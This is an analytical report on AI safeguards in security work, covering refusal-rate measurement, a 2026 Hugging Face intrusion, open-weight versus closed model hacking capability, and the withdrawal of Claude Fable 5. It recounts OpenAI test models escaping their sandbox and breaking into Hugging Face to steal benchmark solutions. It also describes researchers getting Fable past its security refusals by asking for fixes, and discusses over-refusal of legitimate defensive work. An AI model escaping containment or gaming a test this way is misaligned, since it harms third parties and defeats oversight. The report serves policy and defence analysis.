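Software labelled the 2,390 answers by searching for certain phrases, and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of them. Some of the phrases, such as "I can't assist", are hard to misread. But the software also counted any answer that contained "potentially malicious" or "could be used for". A helpful answer about malware might well call a file potentially malicious, and good hardening advice might warn that an open port could be used for an attack. This may partly explain why hardening had such a high refusal rate.

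The same flaw could distort the comparison between requests with and without attack terms. Helpful answers about attacks probably contain these phrases more often than other answers do, so the software would wrongly count more of them as refusals even if the models treated every request alike.

Three of the researchers checked the software against their own judgement on 200 answers. The software flagged 100 as refusals, while the researchers counted 70. They disagreed on 40 answers, so the software must have wrongly flagged 35 and missed 5 real refusals. Campbell and colleagues conclude from this that their published rates are upper bounds, but that isn't certain, because the sample must have contained an unusually large share of flagged answers. The software flagged half the sample but only 12.2% of the whole set.

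If the same error rates held throughout the study, about 189 of the 291 flagged answers were real refusals, and the software missed about 105 more among the 2,099 answers it passed. That makes about 294 refusals, almost exactly the published total, so the overall figure of 12% could be about right even though about a third of the software's flags were wrong. The comparisons between groups of requests are less reliable, because they depend on which answers the software mislabelled.

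According to the paper, answers too general to act on count as refusals, but none of its search phrases is designed to find them. Campbell describes the 12.2% as outright refusals only and says there were vague answers as well. If he is right, the share of unhelpful answers was higher than that.

Campbell and colleagues call the requests with and without attack terms "semantically equivalent", but those without the terms appear to be just the rest of the set. A student who writes "payload" is probably asking for something different from a student who doesn't. The researchers describe a test in which they would remove the attack terms from refused requests and keep the meaning, but they report no result.

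It does report one for claims of authorisation. The researchers had a language model rewrite requests to leave out the claim, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, a change of roughly ten requests. This is better evidence than the simple comparison because the tasks stayed much the same. However, the paper says the researchers rewrote refused requests. If they retried only those, the rate could hardly have gone up. Models also often answer differently on a second try, so resending the same requests unchanged would have shown how much of the fall was luck. The paper reports no such control.

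Its one worked example is also less clear-cut than the researchers suggest. A student training for a competition wanted a tool that would scan a network and try default passwords on every web application. Llama refused, then complied with the rewritten version. The student had a legitimate purpose, but an attacker would want the same tool, and many people would think the refusal was more sensible.

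The study doesn't measure harm to the defence, which is its most important limitation for the argument that safeguards favour attackers. Its methods section mentions a comparison between each team's refusal rate and its competition score, but the paper never reports the result. Each record also contains just one message, so a student who reworded a refused question and got an answer half a minute later counts the same as one who gave up.

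Refusals could be a bigger problem for automated security agents, which may not know how to reword a request. At the study's rates, an agent that has to analyse malware and then harden the affected computer would have only a 37% chance of getting through both tasks without a refusal, assuming refusals on the two are independent. Developers also tend to say in such an agent's instructions that it is authorised, which might make refusals more likely, based on these findings.

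### Refusals on the models of 2026

All three models are now old, and it's unclear whether the rates have risen or fallen since. Newer models should be better at understanding context, but providers have added stricter classifiers to the most capable ones. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* described Fable 5's filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. When its author asked Fable "What is protein?", the system passed the question to a weaker model, but by the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. Any measurement of Fable's false positives might therefore be out of date within days.

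Cryptocurrency developers ran into the cyber filters right away. Many of them audit smart contracts, programs that hold and move digital money, because a single flaw can let a thief steal everything a contract holds. A day after Fable's release, Protos' *Anthropic’s new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* collected their complaints. Joseph Delong, who runs Colossus Pay, said that Fable "outright refuses to do a smart contract audit", and a developer known as Banteg claimed that no security-related prompt worked. The security specialist Taylor Monahan thought the model would change nothing for the average person in her field.

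People whose requests went through had less reason to post about it, so these complaints don't show how often requests were refused. They do fit Anthropic's stated policy, under which Fable blocks searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss, so some may describe the safeguards working as intended.

Even Banteg's claim is compatible with Anthropic's figure that at least 95% of sessions ran without a handover to a weaker model. If one session in 25 involved security work, Fable could hand over all of them and still complete 96% of sessions itself. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company recognised that Fable would block some benign requests at first and was working on improvements.

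Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published the share of legitimate security requests that its current safeguards block. The low figures in Anthropic's classifier papers concern weapons of mass destruction and ordinary traffic. A false-positive rate for security work is hard to calculate, because a provider often can't tell whether a blocked user was a criminal. Providers could get a better estimate from customers whose identity and work they have already checked.

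### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an intrusion that began with the upload of a malicious dataset. The company's software ran code hidden in the dataset, which gave the attacker access to one machine. The attacker then collected passwords and keys and moved into several internal systems over a weekend. The company concluded that an AI system had run the whole attack by itself.

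Hugging Face's defences also relied on AI. Its monitoring uses language models to separate real warnings from daily noise, and this led it to discover the break-in. The refusals came at the next stage, when investigators had to work out what the attacker had done.

The investigators had a log of more than 17,000 events. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the summary of the company's later technical timeline, which lists about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. Reading them all at 30 seconds each would take one analyst nearly 150 hours. Most of the actions had failed and some were decoys, but the investigators needed to find the ones that had worked and, above all, learn which passwords and keys the attacker now had.

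The team first gave this job to leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack material, including exploit code and traces of the channel the attacker used to control the machines. Hugging Face did not name the models at first. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, the later timeline names Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The wording implies that they did some of it.

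The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. They used it to reconstruct the sequence of events, list the credentials the attacker had touched and decipher most of the attacker's encrypted code. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the days that the usual methods would have taken. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data and credentials inside the company, which would have been a good reason to use a local model even if Claude had done the work.

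The disclosure advises defenders to test a capable model on their own machines before they need it, and says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that defenders in the middle of an attack need a tool that will look at malicious code and a provider that won't flag their account. He didn't claim that a provider had flagged Hugging Face's account. Delangue has built his business around open models and has opposed restrictions on them before, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but that is no reason to doubt that the refusals happened.

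### How long the refusals delayed the response

Cisco Talos says that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response, but neither Talos nor Hugging Face has published a figure for the delay. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, and by then it could already describe the results of the analysis. The failed attempts with commercial models, the switch and the successful analysis must therefore all have happened within about four days, and the delay was only part of that time, perhaps a small part.

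The last recovered attacker action dates from the afternoon of Monday 13 July, so the intrusion can't have lasted much more than a day after its discovery, and the refusals can't have prolonged it by much. They could still have done damage by delaying the clean-up, since a stolen key works until its owner cancels it. But no published evidence shows that the attacker used any key during that delay.

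Other organizations might have lost more time. As Talos points out, Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, so it could set one up at short notice. A hospital or school district might have had to read the log by hand.

### The attacker was OpenAI's own test

When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it didn't know what had attacked it. It thought someone had either jailbroken a commercial model or used an open-weight one without restrictions. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack.

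OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. To find the limits of the models' abilities, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse cyber requests and had left out the classifiers that guard its commercial products. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the software that enforced this and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions to the test and broke into its systems to get them.

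The incident is good evidence that safeguards can block defenders at a bad moment. It doesn't show how easily attackers get past safeguards, because OpenAI had removed most of the safeguards in advance. Nobody jailbroke a model in this case, and no criminal chose an open-weight model to avoid a refusal.

The incident may even count in favour of safeguards. OpenAI argues in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected this activity as unsafe. If the company's own assessment is right, the same models would have been much less dangerous in the form customers can buy.

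OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, and it informed Hugging Face the next day, a week after the attack had ended. Hugging Face therefore did its first analysis without records from OpenAI, the only company that could have explained the attack.

### How the providers and others responded

OpenAI added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its verified access programme for defenders. This should help Hugging Face in a future incident if it uses OpenAI's models, but the models named in the timeline were Anthropic's. It also doesn't help companies that haven't joined such a programme by the time somebody breaks in. In CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, a reporter asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether safeguards were hindering security work. OpenAI pointed to its announcement about Hugging Face, and Anthropic did not immediately respond.

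The incident soon became part of the political argument about Chinese competition. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway, as Forlini reports. His argument is persuasive for reading logs, which GLM-5.2 evidently did well enough. It applies to finding and exploiting unknown flaws only if Chinese models are about as good at this as the restricted American ones, and Hugging Face's experience provides no evidence that they are.

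Two outsiders quoted by CNA drew more careful conclusions. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, said that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers still have capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, agreed that the restrictions were creating an opening for competitors but thought simply removing them would be a mistake. He wants the companies to decide who gets which capabilities instead of refusing everyone. The two positions are compatible, and Hugging Face could probably accept both.

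### Why the models refused to analyse logs

The competition study and the incident seem to conflict. Students got no refusals for log analysis, while Hugging Face got many. Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response among the benign uses its classifiers should allow.

Much of the conflict comes from how the study sorted requests. Campbell and colleagues used software that checked each request for keywords from eight task categories in a fixed order and assigned it to the first category that matched. Log analysis came last, so the software filed a request that mentioned a log under incident response if it also mentioned a breach or a forensic investigation, and under malware analysis if it also mentioned malware. Only requests without such words could count as log analysis, and most of those were probably simple, such as how to search a log for failed logins.

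Hugging Face's job would almost certainly have fallen into one of the other two categories, where the models refused 18.9% and 34.3% of requests. The study's result for log analysis may also be based on few requests. If there were only 20 and the true refusal rate was 10%, there would still be about a 12% chance of no refusals.

The requests also contained different material. A student's question might be a line or two long, whereas Hugging Face had to submit the attacker's commands and code. A classifier could easily flag a page of working exploit code as dangerous, whatever question came with it. Deciphering the attacker's hidden code makes this problem worse, because a correct answer consists largely of readable attack code, which would look very like malware to a classifier that checks answers.

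A long log also makes at least one mistaken block more likely. Suppose the team had split the log into 170 requests of about 100 actions each. If the safeguards wrongly blocked just 1% of such requests, the team would have only about an 18% chance of getting through the whole log without a block. The models evidently refused far more than 1% here, but this shows how an error rate that a student would barely notice can interrupt a large investigation.

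Finally, the safeguards changed between 2024 and 2026. Fable 5's classifiers have a wide safety margin, though the handover to a weaker Claude Opus model should reduce the effect of false positives. But Opus refused part of the same work, so the handover doesn't seem to have helped much here.

These refusals were probably errors by Anthropic's own standards, unlike the smart-contract refusals, which its policy seems to require. Anthropic could make fewer such errors without permitting any kind of work it now means to forbid. It would still have to be careful, because an attacker could present exploit code as evidence from a break-in and ask why it failed. But a provider should be able to allow a summary of what an attack did while refusing to help fix it.

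### The safety penalty

Cisco Talos uses the Hugging Face incident to make a general argument about what it calls the safety penalty, the friction that arises when safeguards designed for the general public get in the way of security work. Talos thinks accepting the penalty used to make sense because commercial models were so much better than the alternatives. It argues that the best commercial models now have tighter safeguards while open-weight models have nearly caught up in reasoning, so defenders put up with more refusals for a smaller advantage.

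Talos's remedy is "operational sovereignty", meaning that an organisation decides what its AI may do. A company that can't buy its own hardware can rent computing power from a service that runs whichever model the customer chooses, though capacity free of the service's own filters is often scarce. The most unusual proposal is for companies in one industry to jointly pay for a model without outside restrictions. Talos admits that the companies would have to agree on rules for its use, and that they would all need it at once if someone attacked the whole industry.

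Talos leaves the size of the penalty open. A simple estimate is

time lost = number of requests × refusal rate × time lost per refusal

For example, an investigation with 200 requests and a refusal rate of 12%, about the rate in the competition, would have 24 refusals. If an analyst has to spend ten minutes doing each refused task by hand, the team loses four hours, compared with four minutes if software automatically sends each refused request to a second model in ten seconds. In this example, having a fallback ready saves more time than any likely improvement in the refusal rate, which supports Talos's advice to prepare one. It also suggests that well-prepared defenders can make the penalty from refusals quite small, as long as the second model is good enough for the task.

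Talos overstates its case when it says that attackers face none of this penalty. In its own study of attackers' logs, the operator of the denial-of-service tool had to argue with a model over repairs. Attackers who avoid such arguments by switching to a weaker model may lose some capability.

Talos also recommends that security teams start by measuring how often their models refuse requests. Few organisations seem to have published such numbers, which would be more informative than the competition study because they would cover current models and professional work. Teams would also need to record how long each refused task took to finish, since a refusal rate doesn't distinguish a ten-second delay from a day-long one.

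## Capability comparisons: open-weight models and a model of the balance

A safeguard may stop an attacker from using the best commercial model, but the attacker can then download an open-weight one. In that case the safeguard has taken away only the difference between the two. Cisco Talos thinks this difference has become small. Several organisations measured it in 2026, and their answers depend heavily on the task and on which closed model they used for comparison. (A closed model is one that people can use only through its developer.)

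### How many months behind

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models. Testers gave two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the same tests as earlier closed models. For each, they found the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two release dates.

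Part of the testing used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen need only a general technical background, and eight would normally take someone with ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, so it was four months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

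AISI also ran the models against The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It is also unclear whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it is bad at following a long plan.

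These results give a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The true lag could be slightly shorter, because the testers made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of results from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives a general estimate of how far open-weight models trail and a newer estimate for hacking. On Epoch's general index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch also puts the gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the four-month figure can understate the gap.

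Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was 6 to 7 months behind in hacking. According to Epoch's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Epoch's cyber index draws on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. The October estimate doesn't prove that the gap has widened since AISI's test, because the two organisations used different tasks.

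Lyptus Research instead measured the length of hacking tasks a model can handle, in hours of human work. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that open models lagged closed models by about 5.7 months on Lyptus's 291 tasks. The length of task that the best models could handle had also been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. These figures imply that an open model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model could.

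The real gap may be larger than most of these numbers suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But people who run private benchmarks often rely on outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can lower a model's score.

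### How much capability those months are worth

A lag in months is a poor measure of what an attacker loses by using an open-weight model, because closed models sometimes improve a lot in a short time. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the closed models GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 nearly completed The Last Ones, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 on average.

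Exploit development shows the difference more clearly. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. Its score is the share of possible milestones it reaches, which range from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses.

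The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used ExploitBench on an open-weight model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and then on another with its British counterpart, UK AISI, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the American average from the joint test. The GLM-5.3 figures are from its developer, Z.ai, as reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

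| Tester | Open-weight model | Closed model | Open score as a share of closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2: 21.4% | Mythos Preview: 57.2% | 37% |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3: 32.2% | Leading US models: 76.2% on average | 42% |
| Z.ai, August 2026 | GLM-5.3: 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | 70% |

GLM-5.2 scored little more than a third of what Mythos Preview did on this benchmark. This contradicts the common impression, found in IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*, that GLM-5.2 is on par with Mythos on benchmarks.

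Even the last column may overstate what the open-weight models can do, because it gives points for partial progress, while an attacker often needs a complete exploit. Kimi K3 failed to produce an exploit that could run arbitrary code for any of the 41 flaws, while the leading US models produced one for 20 flaws on average. But Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it access. The better closed models may add little for an attacker with targets like that.

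GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap considerably. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that when Anthropic ran ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. Mythos Preview dates from April and GLM-5.3 from August, so on this measure an open-weight model caught up in about four months. But Anthropic had released the stronger Mythos 5 in the meantime. By Z.ai's own figures, Mythos 5 solved 247 tasks on ExploitGym, another set of exploit tasks, while GLM-5.3 solved 130.

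Memory may account for some of GLM-5.3's results. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular in which the model had to find flaws the testers had planted in open-source code. Code that GLM-5.3 remembered from its training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Closed models also use remembered code, so this doesn't necessarily distort the comparison, but such tests can overstate how well any model would find flaws in unfamiliar code.

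Irregular also ran 13 simulated multi-step attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an open-weight model. Memory can't explain all of the model's results, because Anthropic's researchers used it to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if people worry about open models. The jyn.dev post *a year to fix security* notes this motive but still says Anthropic is right about the danger.

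Refusals barely affected any of these results. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests in CAISI's test but none of ten exploit-development tasks, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's scenarios. Users who run an open-weight model can also remove its refusals, and Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 kept most of its normal abilities without them. For the closed models, CAISI switched off the classifiers and other outside safeguards before measuring exploit skills. The gap in scores is therefore a reasonable measure of how much capability those safeguards keep from an attacker who would otherwise use an open-weight model.

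### A simple model of the balance

The model below is an illustration with partly invented numbers. It has one attacker and one defender, each of whom would get 100 units of value from the frontier model (the best closed one) if it had no safeguards. The attacker can either switch to an open-weight substitute or jailbreak the frontier model, and chooses the better option:

attacker's loss = F − max(S, F − J)

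F is the value of the frontier model, here 100, and S is the value of the best open-weight substitute. J is how much jailbreaking reduces the frontier model's value, through time spent, lost accounts and the lower quality of many jailbroken answers. The loss is the smaller of J and the capability gap, F − S.

The defender can put up with refusals or switch:

defender's loss = min(r × c, K)

Here r is the share of the defender's work that the model refuses, c is the defender's loss if the model refuses all of it, and K is the loss from switching models. K includes the capability gap, because a defender who switches also gets the weaker model, and 5 units for hosting it.

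The net effect is the attacker's loss minus the defender's loss, so a positive number means that the safeguard hurts the attacker more.

Suppose jailbreaking costs 30 units, the model refuses 20% of the defender's work, and c is 100, so the defender loses 20 units to refusals. The wide-gap case sets S at 42, because Kimi K3 scored 42% of the leading US average on ExploitBench. The narrow-gap case sets S at 89, because GLM-5.3 built 89% as many exploits as Mythos Preview. Treating test scores as value to an attacker is crude, but it bases both cases on real measurements.

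| | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the substitute (S) | 42 | 89 |
| Value of the jailbroken frontier model (F − J) | 70 | 70 |
| Attacker's better option | Jailbreak | Switch |
| **Attacker's loss** | **30** | **11** |
| Cost of refusals (r × c) | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of switching (K) | 58 + 5 = 63 | 11 + 5 = 16 |
| Defender's better option | Put up with refusals | Switch |
| **Defender's loss** | **20** | **16** |
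| **Net effect** | **+10** | **−5** |

The net effect changes sign when the gap is 20 units, the same amount the defender loses to refusals. Above that, it rises with the gap until the gap reaches 30, where jailbreaking becomes the attacker's better option and the net effect stops rising. Below a gap of 15, both sides switch to open-weight models and lose the same capability, so the defender is worse off only by the 5 units it loses to hosting.

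More generally, the safeguard hurts the attacker more only if the capability gap and the attacker's loss from jailbreaking are both larger than the defender's loss from refusals. A wide gap doesn't help if jailbreaking is easy. If someone published a universal jailbreak with no drawbacks, the attacker in the wide-gap case would lose nothing and the defender would still lose 20. This is worse than any outcome with a narrow gap, because the defender has no good substitute to switch to.

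Fewer false positives can make the net effect positive in the narrow-gap case. If the model refused 5% of the defender's work instead of 20%, the defender would lose 5 units and the attacker 11, for a net effect of +6. A provider has some control over how often its model refuses legitimate work, though it can't control how good its competitors' open-weight models are.

The result depends on the choice of closed model as much as on anything in the formula. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, an attacker stopped by Fable's safeguards loses access to the abilities of Mythos 5, not those of Mythos Preview. On Z.ai's ExploitBench figures, GLM-5.3 rates 70 in this comparison, which makes the gap 30 and the net effect +10. Safeguards can therefore look harmful when the open-weight model is compared with a closed model from April and useful when it is compared with one from June.

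Governments could also change the defender's options. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues against banning Chinese models from the United States, because American companies may need them to defend themselves, as Hugging Face needed GLM-5.2. In the model of the balance, a ban would prevent a law-abiding defender from switching to a Chinese model but wouldn't stop a criminal from using one. It would raise the defender's loss in the narrow-gap case from 16 to 20 and lower the net effect to −9. Sherman accepts that Chinese models could contain hidden backdoors, and K should include that risk.

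### What the model leaves out

Some attackers give up after a refusal instead of switching to a substitute. A beginner who gives up loses everything the model would have provided, however good the substitutes are. If beginners would get the full 100 units from the frontier model, only 6% of attackers would have to give up to bring the narrow-gap case back to zero. But judging from Talos's logs, beginners seem to get much less out of a model than skilled attackers do. If they would get only 30 units, about 26% would have to give up.

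Nobody seems to know the actual share. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easily they could use GLM-5.2 for attacks. It also reports that criminals' skills haven't caught up with their wish to use AI. Forum users who have already found this substitute are not the people most likely to give up.

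The model assigns hosting costs only to the defender. If the attacker paid the same 5 units, the net effect in the narrow-gap case would be zero. Large open-weight models don't run on an ordinary laptop, and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips. Talos says a security team can take months to buy such chips. Attackers need them too, but they don't need a purchasing department's approval, and some use stolen computing power.

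Either side can avoid buying hardware by paying a company to host an open-weight model. AISI estimates that, at the developers' list prices, a long run on The Last Ones costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An attacker who switches to an open-weight model may therefore save money. These prices exclude the staff time a defender needs to set up the model, connect it to internal systems and check that confidential data stays safe.

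The model of the balance also omits detection. A provider can no longer detect an attacker who switches to a privately run model. In the wide-gap case, the attacker stays and has to jailbreak the frontier model, so the provider can still catch them. In the narrow-gap case, the attacker escapes detection by switching and gives up only 11 units. Including detection would therefore make strict refusals look worse when the gap is narrow.

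Finally, a unit lost by an attacker may matter more or less than a unit lost by a defender. In the narrow-gap case, the safeguard is worthwhile only if society values a unit of attacker loss more than about 1.5 times as much as a unit of defender loss. In the wide-gap case, that ratio only has to exceed about 0.67. These thresholds are close together compared with our uncertainty about the ratio. One exploit against a hospital could do more harm than thousands of delayed log searches, but defenders far outnumber attackers, and a delay that lets an intruder stay in a hospital's network can be just as harmful as an exploit.

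This is the main reason not to treat the sign of the model's result as a finding. The model is more useful for showing what would change the result, and for ruling out the claim that a good substitute alone makes safeguards harmful. When attackers and defenders can both switch to a substitute easily, safeguards have little effect on either side.

### What a few months' delay is worth

Open-weight models may match the frontier within months, but defenders with access to the best closed models can still use those months to prepare. AISI calls the gap "preparation time", and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, draws the same conclusion from AISI's results in his newsletter, Import AI (2026).

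Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser shows how much a defender can do with a head start. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025. It sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users. The pace increased with Mythos Preview. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

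In both cases Mozilla benefited from a model that the public couldn't use at the time. Anthropic ran the two-week search in January 2026, before it released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, and gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Both successes are therefore evidence for giving defenders early access to a model, not for selling everyone a model that refuses a lot of security work.

Mozilla is also an unusually well-prepared defender. It has a full-time security team, and Firefox updates itself on most users' computers. But many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for only 97 of them, or about 6%. Some projects may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic, and others had only just received the reports, but finding flaws was still much faster than fixing them.

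Users then have to install the fixes, which jyn.dev calls the remaining hard part. Until they do, the fix can put them at risk by showing attackers where the flaw is. Working backwards from a patch to an exploit used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits for 8 of them without human help. It also built 8 complete exploits from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public.

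By the end of October an open-weight model could do some of this too. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A patch that users installed in May was therefore safer to publish than the same patch would be in November, when anyone with $1,000 might exploit the flaw before the update arrived. This makes the early months of a lead more valuable than they appear, but only for software whose users update quickly.

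Open-weight models help defenders too, and Clem Delangue of Hugging Face says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI-risk non-profit, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He thinks the industry shouldn't release dangerous capabilities openly, because attackers move faster than defenders. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew can. Delangue's point applies best when one organisation can make a fix and distribute it to everyone, as Mozilla does. A hospital with old, hard-to-update equipment is closer to Papadatos's example, and a few months may not be long enough to replace that equipment.

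Z.ai warned in August that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners had access first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the lasting registration requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic put on their most capable hacking models. Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, so the partners could have found many in that time, but most software makers would struggle to write, test and distribute the fixes before the weights came out.

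A series of short leads could still help defenders, because each new closed model finds flaws that its predecessors missed, and repaired flaws stay repaired when open-weight models catch up. Jeff Crume, an engineer at IBM, expects the companies always to be "fighting a losing battle" with guardrails, but he thinks it is worth fighting and says the good news is that flaws can be found before attackers find them. Defenders benefit from a lead only if the people who maintain vulnerable software can use the new model during that time. If its safeguards refuse their requests to look for flaws, they may have to wait, as attackers do, for an open-weight model with the same abilities.

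## Case report: the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, defenders lost access to two of the best models for finding software flaws. Researchers at Amazon had gotten Claude Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards were supposed to block, and the US government responded with export controls. The parties disagreed about whether the researchers had found a jailbreak, and the dispute led the industry to start drafting a common scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are.

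### From release to withdrawal

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. In the month before, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody objected.

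Security professionals quickly found the safeguards excessive. Cryptocurrency developers couldn't get their contracts audited, and the signatories of a later open letter recalled that people in their field had joked about the protections on launch day. Anthropic had expected some frustration but accepted a wide safety margin so that it could offer the model's other abilities to everyone.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about its researchers' report. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the White House by phone. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

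Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Both accounts could be accurate, but they leave it unclear whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix the problem first. Both sources are anonymous, and each had a reason to blame the other side.

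At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent Anthropic a letter that placed both models under export controls. Under US rules, giving a technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if that person is in the United States. The order therefore covered foreign customers, foreigners living in America and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. on its fourth day of availability.

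On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July, after about 18 days offline.

### What Amazon's researchers did

Katie Moussouris of Luta Security has given the fullest public account of the report, which Anthropic showed her privately. Moussouris created the first bug-bounty programmes at Microsoft and the Pentagon and serves on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. When she wrote her account, she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

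According to Moussouris, the researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote new code with planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to review the code for security issues, and Fable refused. When they asked the models to fix the code instead, Fable produced patches. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the patches, a process that involved several manual steps.

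Anthropic says the method got Fable to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* cites several unnamed people who said Amazon was mainly worried about "proofs of concept", short programs that prove a flaw is real by using it.

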